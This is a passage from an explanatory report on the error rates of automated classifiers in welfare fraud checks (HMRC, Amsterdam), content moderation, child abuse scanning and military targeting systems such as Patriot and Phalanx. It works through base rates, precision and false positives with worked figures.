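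That reasoning compares suspension only with doing nothing, but HMRC could have written to families first. Waiting a month for an answer would cost four or five weekly payments of £27.05 for an emigrant with one child, and HMRC could try to recover that money. Stopping the payment first saves this small sum when the classification is correct, but takes income from a family without warning when it is wrong. A precision of 61% justified a letter, but not necessarily a suspension.

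When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it made the matching less reliable. It dropped the early check of tax records because experienced staff were unavailable and it considered the check too complicated for temporary workers. The travel data also covered the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only later. HMRC's chief executive reported the outcomes of the expanded scheme in a letter to Parliament (Marks, 2026).

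| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Period of travel examined | 12 months | 5 years |
| Check for UK wages | before suspension | after suspension |
| Families whose payments stopped | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | about 9,300 |
| Found eligible | 1,411 | about 14,400 |
| Share of decided suspensions that were right | 61% | 39% |

Airline data can make people look as if they have emigrated when they have not. Some flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel. Others cancelled their trips but still appeared in the data, which come mainly from details that passengers give before they travel. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a family that booked a holiday in Portugal for October 2023 but could not go because of a serious illness. HMRC's letter arrived two years later.

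Other errors came from bad data. The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a family that spent five days in Vienna and flew both ways through Heathrow, yet HMRC had no record of their return. A complete record of flights would have cleared this family, but clearing someone who came home by ferry would require a different source of data.

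Look-alikes caused more errors in Northern Ireland, where residents can fly abroad, return to an airport in the Republic of Ireland and drive home across an open border. Of the 826 people there whom HMRC investigated, 744 were eligible, so 90% of the matches were wrong, compared with about 60% elsewhere. HMRC now excludes Northern Ireland residents who travelled to the Republic. Those who had gone to other destinations were ineligible about as often as claimants in the rest of the UK, so the higher error rate came from journeys involving the Republic.

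Checking tax records early would have prevented some of the wrongful suspensions. A simpler version of the check, which HMRC introduced after problems emerged, cleared 5,327 families. If HMRC had cleared them before suspending payments, about half the suspensions would have been right instead of 39%, but roughly 9,000 eligible families would still have lost their payments. Writing to families first would have spared most of those 9,000, provided they replied.

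HMRC told the auditors that staff made the decisions to suspend payments, so by its account these were not autonomous judgments. But without the wage check, the staff had little evidence except the travel match. The families also had difficulty clearing themselves. Most of them probably received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, according to the National Audit Office, and HMRC asked for evidence such as bank statements, travel tickets and medical records.

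Before the rollout, HMRC estimated that its enquiries would affect less than 1% of eligible recipients, and expected them to face a small administrative burden. The estimate was correct, since 14,400 families is about 0.2% of all families receiving the benefit. But most of the families whose payments stopped were eligible.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with rail and sea data, the early wage check and a month for people to reply before it stops any payment. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of those 650 people ineligible. The matching may have improved, but the most important change is that people who are wrongly matched now get a letter first.

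### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid this kind of failure by testing its software before relying on it. Smart Check was a machine-learning model that scored welfare applications and sent those above a threshold to an investigator. The investigator could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home, but a flag did not automatically lead to rejection. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

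Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of the training cases were "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged about 7% of people. The journalists published enough figures on the original model to calculate its error rates. The last column below applies these rates to a population in which 7% of applications deserve investigation.

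| Applicants | Worthy cases flagged | Other cases flagged | Likelihood ratio | Precision in the city's data | Precision at a 7% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 44% | 26% | 1.7 | 60% | 11% |
| Non-Dutch | 59% | 44% | 1.3 | 67% | 9% |

The model's likelihood ratios were below 2, and it seemed useful only because about half the cases in the city's data were targets. The base rate also hid the model's worse performance on non-Dutch applicants. In the city's data, flags on them were right more often than flags on Dutch applicants, but the model was worse at identifying which of their cases were worth investigating and wrongly flagged a much larger share of innocent people.

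The city responded by giving some training cases more weight until the model wrongly flagged similar shares of each group. In internal tests, the new version seemed fairer than the caseworkers and 20% more accurate. In 2023, the city ran it on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at choosing whom to investigate. It was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens, the reverse of the original bias.

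The pilot's flags were therefore right about as often as the caseworkers' flags, which was somewhat less than half the time according to Pulitzer Center's figures. That is much better than the projection in the table. The new version may have been more accurate than the original, or more than 7% of applications may have deserved investigation. The city also admitted that the label was subjective, so what counted as a target may have differed between the training data and the pilot.

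Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low for real applications and would have been easy to correct. Raising it might not have removed the new bias. Part of that bias could have been due to chance, because the pilot covered so few applications. The project's manager wanted another year of testing, but the city stopped the project in November 2023.

The Participation Council, which advised the city on behalf of welfare recipients, had objected to the whole project, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. After the trial, the city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch citizens. Unlike officials in Michigan, those in Amsterdam measured the mistaken flags and ended the trial within months, before it had affected many people.

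### What the records leave out

In Amsterdam and in HMRC's pilot, people investigated the flagged cases. But when a bank blocks a payment outright, it never sees the outcome that would have shown whether the payment was fraudulent. An honest customer may complain but may also just use another card, and a thief will not confirm the fraud. If the bank counts every block without a complaint as a fraud prevented, it will overstate the classifier's precision. A new model trained on those records would learn to repeat the old one's mistakes.

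A bank can get better evidence by releasing a small random sample of the payments it would have blocked and seeing which ones customers dispute. If the bank in the earlier example blocked flagged payments but released a random one in 50, about 108 of the 5,400 would go through, including about eight frauds. The bank would pay for those eight, and would need many such samples for a precise estimate. An agency that stops benefits can do the same at less risk by continuing to pay a random group of flagged recipients while it investigates.

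HMRC's pilot also did not measure how many emigrants the match missed, because HMRC investigated only the people it matched in its random sample. The false positive rate calculated above counts the other 195,738 people as innocent, though some of them may have emigrated without leaving a suspicious travel record. This barely affects the false positive rate, because almost all of them must have been innocent, but it affects sensitivity a great deal. If 2,245 more emigrants went unnoticed, the match caught only half of the emigrants in the sample. HMRC could estimate how many it missed by checking a random few thousand of the people it did not match.

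An investigation does not always establish the truth either. Michigan treated a failure to reply as proof of fraud, and HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply. Some had presumably emigrated, but others may have missed the letter, and both count as correct flags in the records. HMRC's later decision to accept confirmation by telephone could have caused the opposite error by clearing ineligible people. The 39% figure for the first rollout could therefore be too high or too low.

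Even the date of the count matters. The Marks letter gives the number of closed cases from the first rollout month by month.

| End of month | Cases closed | Found ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 13,800 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 18,100 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 23,300 | 41% |
| July 2026 (to the 27th) | 23,700 | 39% |

In December, more than 90% of the closed cases were wrong flags, but wrong flags tended to close sooner. Eligible families had a strong reason to reply quickly, and HMRC used tax records to clear thousands of them, while the cases of people who had left took months to close. The same effect could distort the early results from 2026, when HMRC had closed only about 650 of 4,100 new cases.

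Published totals differed too. *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused* (Sledge, 2026) reported that HMRC's chief executive told MPs in January that 17,048 of the families were legitimate claimants. The later letter gives 13,100 as the number cleared by the end of that month. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* refers to "over 8000" eligible claimants, apparently leaving out the 5,327 whom HMRC cleared using tax records.

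Fraudsters also change their behaviour when they learn what a classifier looks for. A thief who knows that banks flag large purchases from new devices can make small purchases or imitate the customer's usual device. A parent living abroad who hears about the 12-week rule can visit more often. Fraudsters who adapt in these ways resemble honest people more closely, so the classifier misses more of them at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold to catch them also flags more of the honest people they resemble.

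## Operating records: content moderation

In the second half of 2025, eight large social media platforms sent the European Union about 630 million records of moderation decisions, such as removing a post. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that TikTok handled about 91% of its decisions entirely automatically. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, although it acted almost instantly. A platform still has the posts it removed, so it can check later whether each removal was right, unlike a bank that has blocked a payment.

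### Matching and classifying

Matching software converts each uploaded file into a short code, called a hash, and looks for it on a list of hashes from files that people have already judged. A classifier instead uses patterns it learned from examples to score material that nobody has judged.

An exact hash such as MD5 changes completely if anyone alters the file, so two different files almost never match, but the check is easy to evade. PhotoDNA gives similar codes to images that look alike, so it can match a resized copy. It can also occasionally match an unrelated picture, and this becomes more likely as the list of known images grows.

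Many matching errors come from mistakes in the list. If someone adds a harmless file by mistake, the software will flag every copy of it. Matching also ignores why something was posted, so a news report that shows part of a propaganda video can match the original. A classifier can find material that isn't on the list, but it can be wrong about anything that resembles a target, so its errors depend much more on look-alikes than matching errors do.

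The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives error figures for software that detects child sexual abuse. At Google, human reviewers rejected 10 of 1,834 hash matches in 2024, or 0.5%. At Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, moderators took no action on 13% of the cases that software had flagged as possible new abuse images or grooming. The comparison is rough because the companies also have different users and look for different things.

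### From a score to a decision

A platform can set several thresholds for the same classifier. It might remove the highest-scoring posts automatically, send less certain ones to human reviewers, and demote others, which means showing them to fewer people. Demotion does less harm than removal when the classifier is wrong, so a platform can reasonably demote at a lower score. But people who don't notice a demotion can't appeal it, so the platform is less likely to discover mistaken demotions.

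Most kinds of violation are rare. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08% of what people saw on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21%. These figures are shares of views, so posts seen more often count for more.

Suppose that a platform receives a billion posts, 0.2% of them break a rule, and its classifier catches 80% of those, or 1.6 million.

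| False positive rate | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,980,000 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 998,000 | 62% |
| 0.01% | 99,800 | 94% |

Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, automatic removal would take down almost a million harmless posts. Having people review all 2.6 million flags instead would take about 21,700 hours at 30 seconds per flag. A platform also has many rules, and ten classifiers with this false positive rate could wrongly flag up to ten million posts.

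Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives figures of a similar size. The company removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and removed less than 0.1% of all items by mistake. A rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million mistaken removals for every 100 billion items.

### Look-alikes for different rules

| Target | Look-alike | What tells them apart |
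|---|---|---|
| Terrorist propaganda | News footage of the same event | Who posted it, and with what commentary |
| Abuse | A post quoting abuse to report or condemn it | Whether the writer endorses the words |
| Sexual images of children | Medical or family photographs | Why someone took and shared the picture |
| Disinformation | Satire | Whether the writer expects readers to believe it |

Posts often lack the information needed to tell a violation from a harmless look-alike. In 2021 Google's software flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his young son for a doctor. Google closed the father's account and kept it closed even after the police found no crime. A more accurate image classifier would not have solved this, because the photographs did not show why he had taken them.

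Look-alikes can become more common along with targets. Meta attributes a rise in violent content in early 2026 to real-world events. A war produces both banned footage and legitimate reporting on it, and some people post far more of that reporting than others. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of news footage from a war, a reporter who posts 20 clips has a 64% chance of at least one false flag, assuming independent errors. A platform-wide average false positive rate would not show how much higher the risk is for such reporters.

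Language models might do better because they can consider the words around a quotation or a picture. Meta says that in one test they detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than both its existing software and its human reviewers, but it gives no error rates. It also credits language models with reducing nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Part of that fall may come from a change in measurement, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had announced that AI would also help to measure prevalence from the next report onwards. Neither result shows how often the models mistake quoted abuse for abuse. The language models that checked citations had false positive rates from 4% to 70%, so a good result for one model is weak evidence that another will do well.

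### Error rates in the EU's transparency reports

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that the detailed rules require "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content". But nobody can calculate recall, or sensitivity, from removed content alone, because it also depends on the violating posts the software left up.

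Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures for the second half of 2025. If a platform's three figures describe the same set of posts, they also reveal the base rate in that set. With base rate p, sensitivity s and precision a, the share of posts that the software got wrong is

1 − accuracy = p × [(1 − s) + s(1 − a)/a]

The first term in the brackets counts misses and the second counts false flags. The last column below comes from solving this for p.

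| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube (user posts) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

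TikTok and Facebook report similar precision, but on sets with very different shares of violations. About 96% of the posts in TikTok's set seem to have been violations, so flagging every post would have been about 96% precise. TikTok's likelihood ratio in that set was only about 1.5, although rounding makes this estimate imprecise. The software had probably already flagged the harmless posts in that set as suspicious, so its ratio for ordinary posts could be far higher. Violations were rare in Facebook's set, so its precision implies a likelihood ratio of more than 2,000. Facebook's software missed almost half of the violations.

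A program that never flagged anything would have matched YouTube's accuracy of 98.9%. YouTube's sensitivity is so low that the company may have defined the measure differently. Snapchat's precision, sensitivity and accuracy cannot all describe the same set of posts. With that precision and sensitivity, the software could be wrong about at most 11% of posts, but an accuracy of 84% means it was wrong about 16%.

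The platforms also had to give figures for each official EU language, which could have shown whether speakers of some languages are falsely flagged more often. Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and that Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country. None of these breakdowns separates look-alikes from other harmless posts, so readers cannot recalculate the figures for a different mix of posts.

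### Meta's change of policy in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would focus its automated searches on illegal content and serious violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and rely more on user reports before acting on less serious violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* reports that the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and estimates that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes action against large spam attacks.

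Waiting for a user report raises the base rate of harmful posts among those Meta examines, since users report few of the harmless posts they see. It also means that somebody has to see a harmful post before Meta examines it.

Meta soon announced that it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. But Meta was also removing much less content. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and action against bullying fell from 7.9 million items to 5.1 million. If precision stayed the same, removing half as many posts would also halve the number of mistakes.

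Precision is therefore a better guide to whether Meta's judgments improved. The estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta reported more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and about 91% and 92% by mid-2026. If one removal in ten was wrong in December 2024, precision has barely changed, but if two in ten were wrong, the share of wrong removals has more than halved.

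Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that some harmful content became more common on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, when violent content rose from about 0.06% of views. Violent content had reached between 0.19% and 0.20% by the third quarter, dipped at the end of the year, and then rose to between 0.20% and 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, more than three times the original level.

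Meta attributes much of the 2025 increase to new training for the reviewers who label its samples. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, objects that Meta changed its rules as well as its enforcement, so the figures may not reflect what is on the platforms. When Meta stops banning a kind of post, leaving it up no longer counts as a missed violation. Because the rules, the labelling and the enforcement all changed, the published figures cannot show how much of the increase came from the January decision.

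Banning an account can do more damage than removing a post, because the user may lose years of messages and photographs or the means of running a business. In 2025 and 2026, many Facebook and Instagram users disputed bans, some of which were based on accusations of child sexual exploitation. Small error rates can add up over the life of an account. If software wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless posts and the errors are independent, someone who publishes 500 harmless posts has a 39% chance of at least one false flag.

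The complaints do not show what share of bans were wrong. Meta has acknowledged that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. It has also been reviewing banned accounts, partly to check that it isn't enforcing policies that no longer exist. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, agreed for the first time to examine the company's approach to disabling accounts.

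### Why appeals give a biased estimate of error

Successful appeals can give a misleading measure of a platform's mistakes, although platforms often use them that way. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 20% of the people wrongly affected appeal, and reviewers restore 70% of the posts they appeal, the platform restores 14. Dividing by all removals gives an error rate of 1.4%, when the true rate is 10%. If 2% of the 900 people whose posts did break the rules also appeal, that adds 18 unsuccessful appeals to the first 20, and the success rate among appeals is 14 out of 38, or 37%.

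Meta used restored posts to calculate the error rate of its child abuse detection in the EU. In 2024 it restored about 1,800 of 1.5 million items, an error rate of 0.12%. But users appealed only about 76,900 of the removals, or 5%, and Meta counted all the others as correct. LinkedIn reported an error rate of 0% based on no reversals and at most one complaint.

The appeals process can also distort the result. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the company offers no appeal where there are extreme safety concerns, and it sometimes restores posts because circumstances have changed. PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* reports the Commission's preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram do not let people explain an appeal or submit evidence. Someone who had quoted abuse to condemn it would need to give that explanation or evidence.

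Sampling avoids most of these problems. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how reviewers relabel a sample of removed posts, whether or not anyone appealed. Two reviewers may check the same post, with a third to settle disagreements. However, the reviewers apply Meta's own reading of its rules, and a sample of removed posts doesn't include the violations that Meta missed.

### Scanning for child abuse material

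Searching private messages for child abuse material is the hardest case because such material is extremely rare and both kinds of error can do grave harm. A miss can leave a child with an abuser, and a false flag can expose an innocent family's pictures to strangers and lead to a police investigation.

Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as child abuse material, or 2.7 per million. At that volume, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a million harmless items would raise about 9,600 false flags. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would raise about 9.6 million false flags, and fewer than 0.3% of all its flags would be correct even if it caught all 26,000.

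The European Commission's evaluation does not show how accurate the scanning is, because companies calculated their error rates in different ways and did not separate matching from classification. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, quotes the evaluation as finding that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate.

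Police figures look much worse than the companies' figures. American companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards them to the police in each country. Germany received 205,728 reports in 2024, and its Federal Criminal Police Office found that about 48% did not concern a crime under German law. Swiss federal police put the share at about 80% in earlier years.

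These figures don't measure the software's error rate, because the companies report what appears to break American law or their own rules, and other countries define the crime differently. Teenagers who exchange pictures of themselves may commit a serious offence in one country and none in another. Sweden told the Commission that some of the reports it receives do not reflect crimes under Swedish law, and that several reports can concern the same user. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, but duplicates and missing evidence could explain much of that difference. The figures also leave out false flags that a company's reviewers reject, because police never see them. A report that turns out not to involve a crime can still do harm, because strangers have by then examined someone's private messages.

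About 500 researchers, including the cryptographer Bart Preneel, objected in an open letter in September 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. They argued that existing detectors would produce too many false positives and false negatives across hundreds of millions of users, and that no machine-learning method can find unknown abuse material without many mistakes. They also said that scanning on people's own devices undermines end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message. When governments dropped mandatory scanning on devices that autumn, experts welcomed the change but opposed voluntary scanning too, according to heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts*.

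Child-protection bodies answer that scanning has worked for years. In its *EU academic letter response*, a reply to an earlier letter, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection says of PhotoDNA that "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized" and asks what evidence supports the prediction of millions of errors a day. These organisations worry about undetected abuse. NCMEC's reports about the EU fell from 1.34 million in 2023 to 0.95 million in 2024, a drop NCMEC attributes partly to services adopting end-to-end encryption.

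Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different methods. PhotoDNA matches known images, and Google's error rate of 0.5% supports the claim that matching is precise. That rate is weak evidence about classifiers that look for new images or grooming, which the researchers criticise most strongly. Yubo's error rate of 13% shows that such a classifier can be right most of the time on one app. But the base rate there may be far higher than in ordinary email, and Yubo did not report how much its software missed.

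A temporary EU regulation adopted in July 2026 allows companies to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028, but excludes end-to-end encrypted messages (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*, 2026). Negotiators had also provisionally excluded encrypted messages from the permanent law. However, the German Bar Association has warned that a new Irish proposal would remove the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning (Reuter, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, 2026). As of early December 2026, negotiators had not reached an agreement, and the next round of talks was due on 8 December.

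At least nine governments want companies to be able to search for known images, new images and grooming. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific suspects, with a judge's approval in advance. Limiting searches to suspects would greatly raise the base rate. Suppose one in 100 of the suspects' files were abuse material, and a detector caught all of it but wrongly flagged one harmless file in 1,000. Of the files it flagged, about 91% would be abuse material, compared with less than 0.3% on traffic like Microsoft's. However, these searches would miss abuse material sent by people who are not yet suspects.

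## Field tests and accident investigations: military targeting

Social media companies publish hundreds of millions of moderation records a year, whereas armed forces publish a few accident investigations and scattered test results. These rarely include the number of harmless objects a weapon encountered and correctly left alone, so outsiders usually can't calculate its error rate. The best exception comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft.

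### Patriot in Iraq

A Patriot battery tracks airborne objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. In Iraq, Patriot units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no orders to attack aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they protected. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

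*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the system's history for the Army Research Laboratory, describes the two mistakes in more detail. The system classed a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and three aircrew died. Two of the 11 engagements by American units (18%) therefore destroyed friendly aircraft. American aircrew also made the opposite mistake when they fired on a Patriot battery that they believed was an enemy one.

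Patriot's software classifies tracks, which are the radar's records of individual moving objects. Jets and missiles are both fast, and a jet descending towards a battery can resemble a missile diving at it. A friendly aircraft is supposed to identify itself by answering a coded radio query, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). But the Board found that the version then in use worked very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Inquiries found that the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait*. Without that signal, the software had to classify the Tornado by features that jets and missiles can share.

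The crews also could not easily check with anyone else. The Board described a Patriot battery as "very much alone", because the links that should have combined its data with those of other radars were missing or weak.

The Army had some warning. Hawley reports that the software had misclassified tracks in a series of tests, that later upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and that crews' training did not mention it. The Army assumed that crews would catch the errors and never tested whether they could.

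Their training made this unlikely. According to Hawley, Patriot units had a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", which their apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had encouraged. Crews practised fixed drills instead of difficult judgments, and the Army often gave key posts to inexperienced people. In the Tornado case, the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide. Hawley attributes the crews' behaviour to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, which experiments have found in people who check such advice.

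### Counting the errors

Patriot's 18% error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of engagements. The rate would be far lower if the errors were divided by the number of times a Patriot unit could have observed a friendly aircraft. The Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, and put the number of these possible observations in the millions. If every unit could have seen every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million.

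| What the two errors are divided by | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US units | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible encounters, at one per unit per flight | 2.5 million | about 1 in 1.2 million |

Measured per flight, the system had a likelihood ratio of about 20,000, which would be extraordinary for a medical test, but its precision was only 82% because real targets were so rare. Reaching 90% would have required one error in 41,000 flights instead of two. These rates are rough, since two errors are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 6,000 flights to 1 in 170,000.

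Errors this rare are hard to find by testing. At a rate of one error in 20,500 flights, a test with 300 friendly flights would have only a 1.5% chance of producing one. The Army's tests did reveal misclassifications, which suggests that they included unusually difficult tracks or that the software's error rate was higher in the tests than in the war. To show with 95% confidence that a war with 41,000 flights would have fewer than 0.1 wrongful shoot-downs on average, testers would need about 1.2 million flights without an error.

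### Why the automatic mode fitted badly

The Board traced part of the problem to largely automatic operation, which suits a heavy missile attack. When many missiles arrive together, people can't consider each one, and a slow decision may let a warhead through. In Iraq, nine missiles arrived over 30 days amid 41,000 friendly flights. The Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly objects per enemy one, though its figures give nearly 4,600.

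If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two errors, 99.8% of its engagements would have been correct. The two aircraft would still have been lost, but the automatic mode might have saved many lives by stopping missiles that a slower procedure would have missed. With only nine missiles, it had far fewer chances to do so. Automatic firing was more useful the more missiles Iraq fired, but its danger to aircraft grew with the number of flights.

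Patriot may still have done more good than harm. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths, and a single one landing on a crowded camp could have killed far more than three people. The Board judged the missile defence a substantial success, but said crews could have had much of that benefit with more control over what the system fired at.

The Board recommended fixing the IFF system, sharing radar data more widely and giving operators more control. It also suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would reduce the number of look-alikes a battery encounters. In a passage Hawley quotes from its longer report, the Board asked for training scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

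Giving operators more control is the least certain of these remedies, because an operator with 10 seconds and the same radar track as the software has little basis for overruling it. The other changes would help partly by giving the operator independent evidence. The Board also expected future wars to involve aircraft and missiles attacking together, which would leave a crew even less time for each track.

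In 2006 the Army tested remedies by combining new Patriot software with a coordination centre meant to give commanders a fuller picture. Hawley reported that simulated friendly-fire losses, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The soldiers had not been trained well enough for the test to show whether the new arrangement would have worked with a competent crew. Hawley studies human performance and wrote at the request of a general worried about inattentive operators, so the emphasis on crews is unsurprising, but the Board reached a similar view after examining the whole system.

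### Defending ships

Automatic firing should be safer where few harmless objects behave like targets. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, is a last defence against incoming missiles. Depending on its settings, it either recommends firing or fires by itself at about one nautical mile. It looks for objects that are approaching the ship, could hit it and are moving within a set range of speeds. Far out at sea, very few objects other than weapons should meet those conditions.

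Hesitating can also be deadly. The American frigate Stark had its Phalanx on standby in 1987 when an Iraqi jet hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. In January 2024, a Phalanx on the destroyer Gravely shot down a missile that had come within a mile.

Yet ships have fired on harmless objects, both with Phalanx and with longer-range missiles.

| Year and ship | What the ship fired at | Result |
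|---|---|---|
| 1989, El Paso | Falling remains of a practice drone it had already hit | Rounds struck another US ship and killed an officer |
| 1991, Jarrett | Chaff, a cloud of radar decoys, from the battleship Missouri | Four rounds hit the Missouri |
| 1996, Yūgiri (Japan) | A US aircraft towing a practice target | Aircraft lost, crew survived |
| 2024, Gettysburg | Two US jets returning to their carrier | One shot down, one narrowly missed |

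People share the blame for some of these accidents. Investigators of the 1996 accident found that an officer had given the order to fire too early, and the Gettysburg's captain decided to shoot. But in all four accidents, the look-alike came from the ship's own force or an allied one. A ship alone at sea may meet almost no look-alikes, while one escorting an aircraft carrier has friendly jets flying towards it every day.

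The Gettysburg case shows how quickly a favourable setting can become a bad one. In December 2024 the cruiser was protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The strike group had shot down two anti-ship missiles and two attack drones during a Houthi attack, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Meanwhile, a wave of F/A-18s was returning from a raid on Yemen (The Washington Times, 2025). The cruiser mistook one of them for a Houthi anti-ship missile and fired at it, then fired at another. It also targeted a third but did not fire.

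If these were all the engagements, two of the six were mistakes. The share is this high partly because there were few real threats, though six cases aren't enough to establish a rate.

Several means of telling jets from missiles had failed at the same time. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF system had broken down repeatedly and that the sailors on duty did not know it was failing. The datalink that shares aircraft positions was unreliable, and a radar plane overhead also had problems. The cruiser had also restricted its main radar while a helicopter landed. The Navy later found that the software problem affecting IFF extended beyond cruisers, and said it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system on these ships.

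Some of the crew also mistakenly thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the system showed the jets as "unknown", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Someone who believes that no friendly jets are still flying will naturally treat an approaching object as a threat. In effect, the crew had assumed that the base rate of threats among approaching objects was close to 100%.

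The Navy's own summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), emphasises poor joint training and crew members' failure to challenge mistakes. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group for only seven of the 45 days before the accident. A human decision gave little protection when the captain's information was as poor as the system's, though investigators held that enough information was available for the captain to know better.

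Civilians can be present on the open sea as well. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a warplane and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Hawley found no mention of this widely discussed accident in the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot.

### Project Maven

Patriot and Aegis mostly classify objects by radar, whereas Project Maven's software finds people, vehicles and other objects in images. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 with drone video and later added satellite images. The resulting platform, Maven Smart System, combines imagery with other intelligence and helps staff choose targets. People approve the strikes, so Maven refers cases to them instead of acting on its own.

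Maven's best-known accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg story by the journalist Katrina Manson. A later summary, *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, says Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It adds that Maven did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data.

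More detail has since come out in a book by Manson about the project. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the book, and Manson discussed its findings in an interview with The Wire China.

| Setting | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections were wrong |
| Tests with the 18th Airborne Corps | 60% of objects identified, against 84% for analysts |
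| Philippines | Accuracy of 30% or lower |
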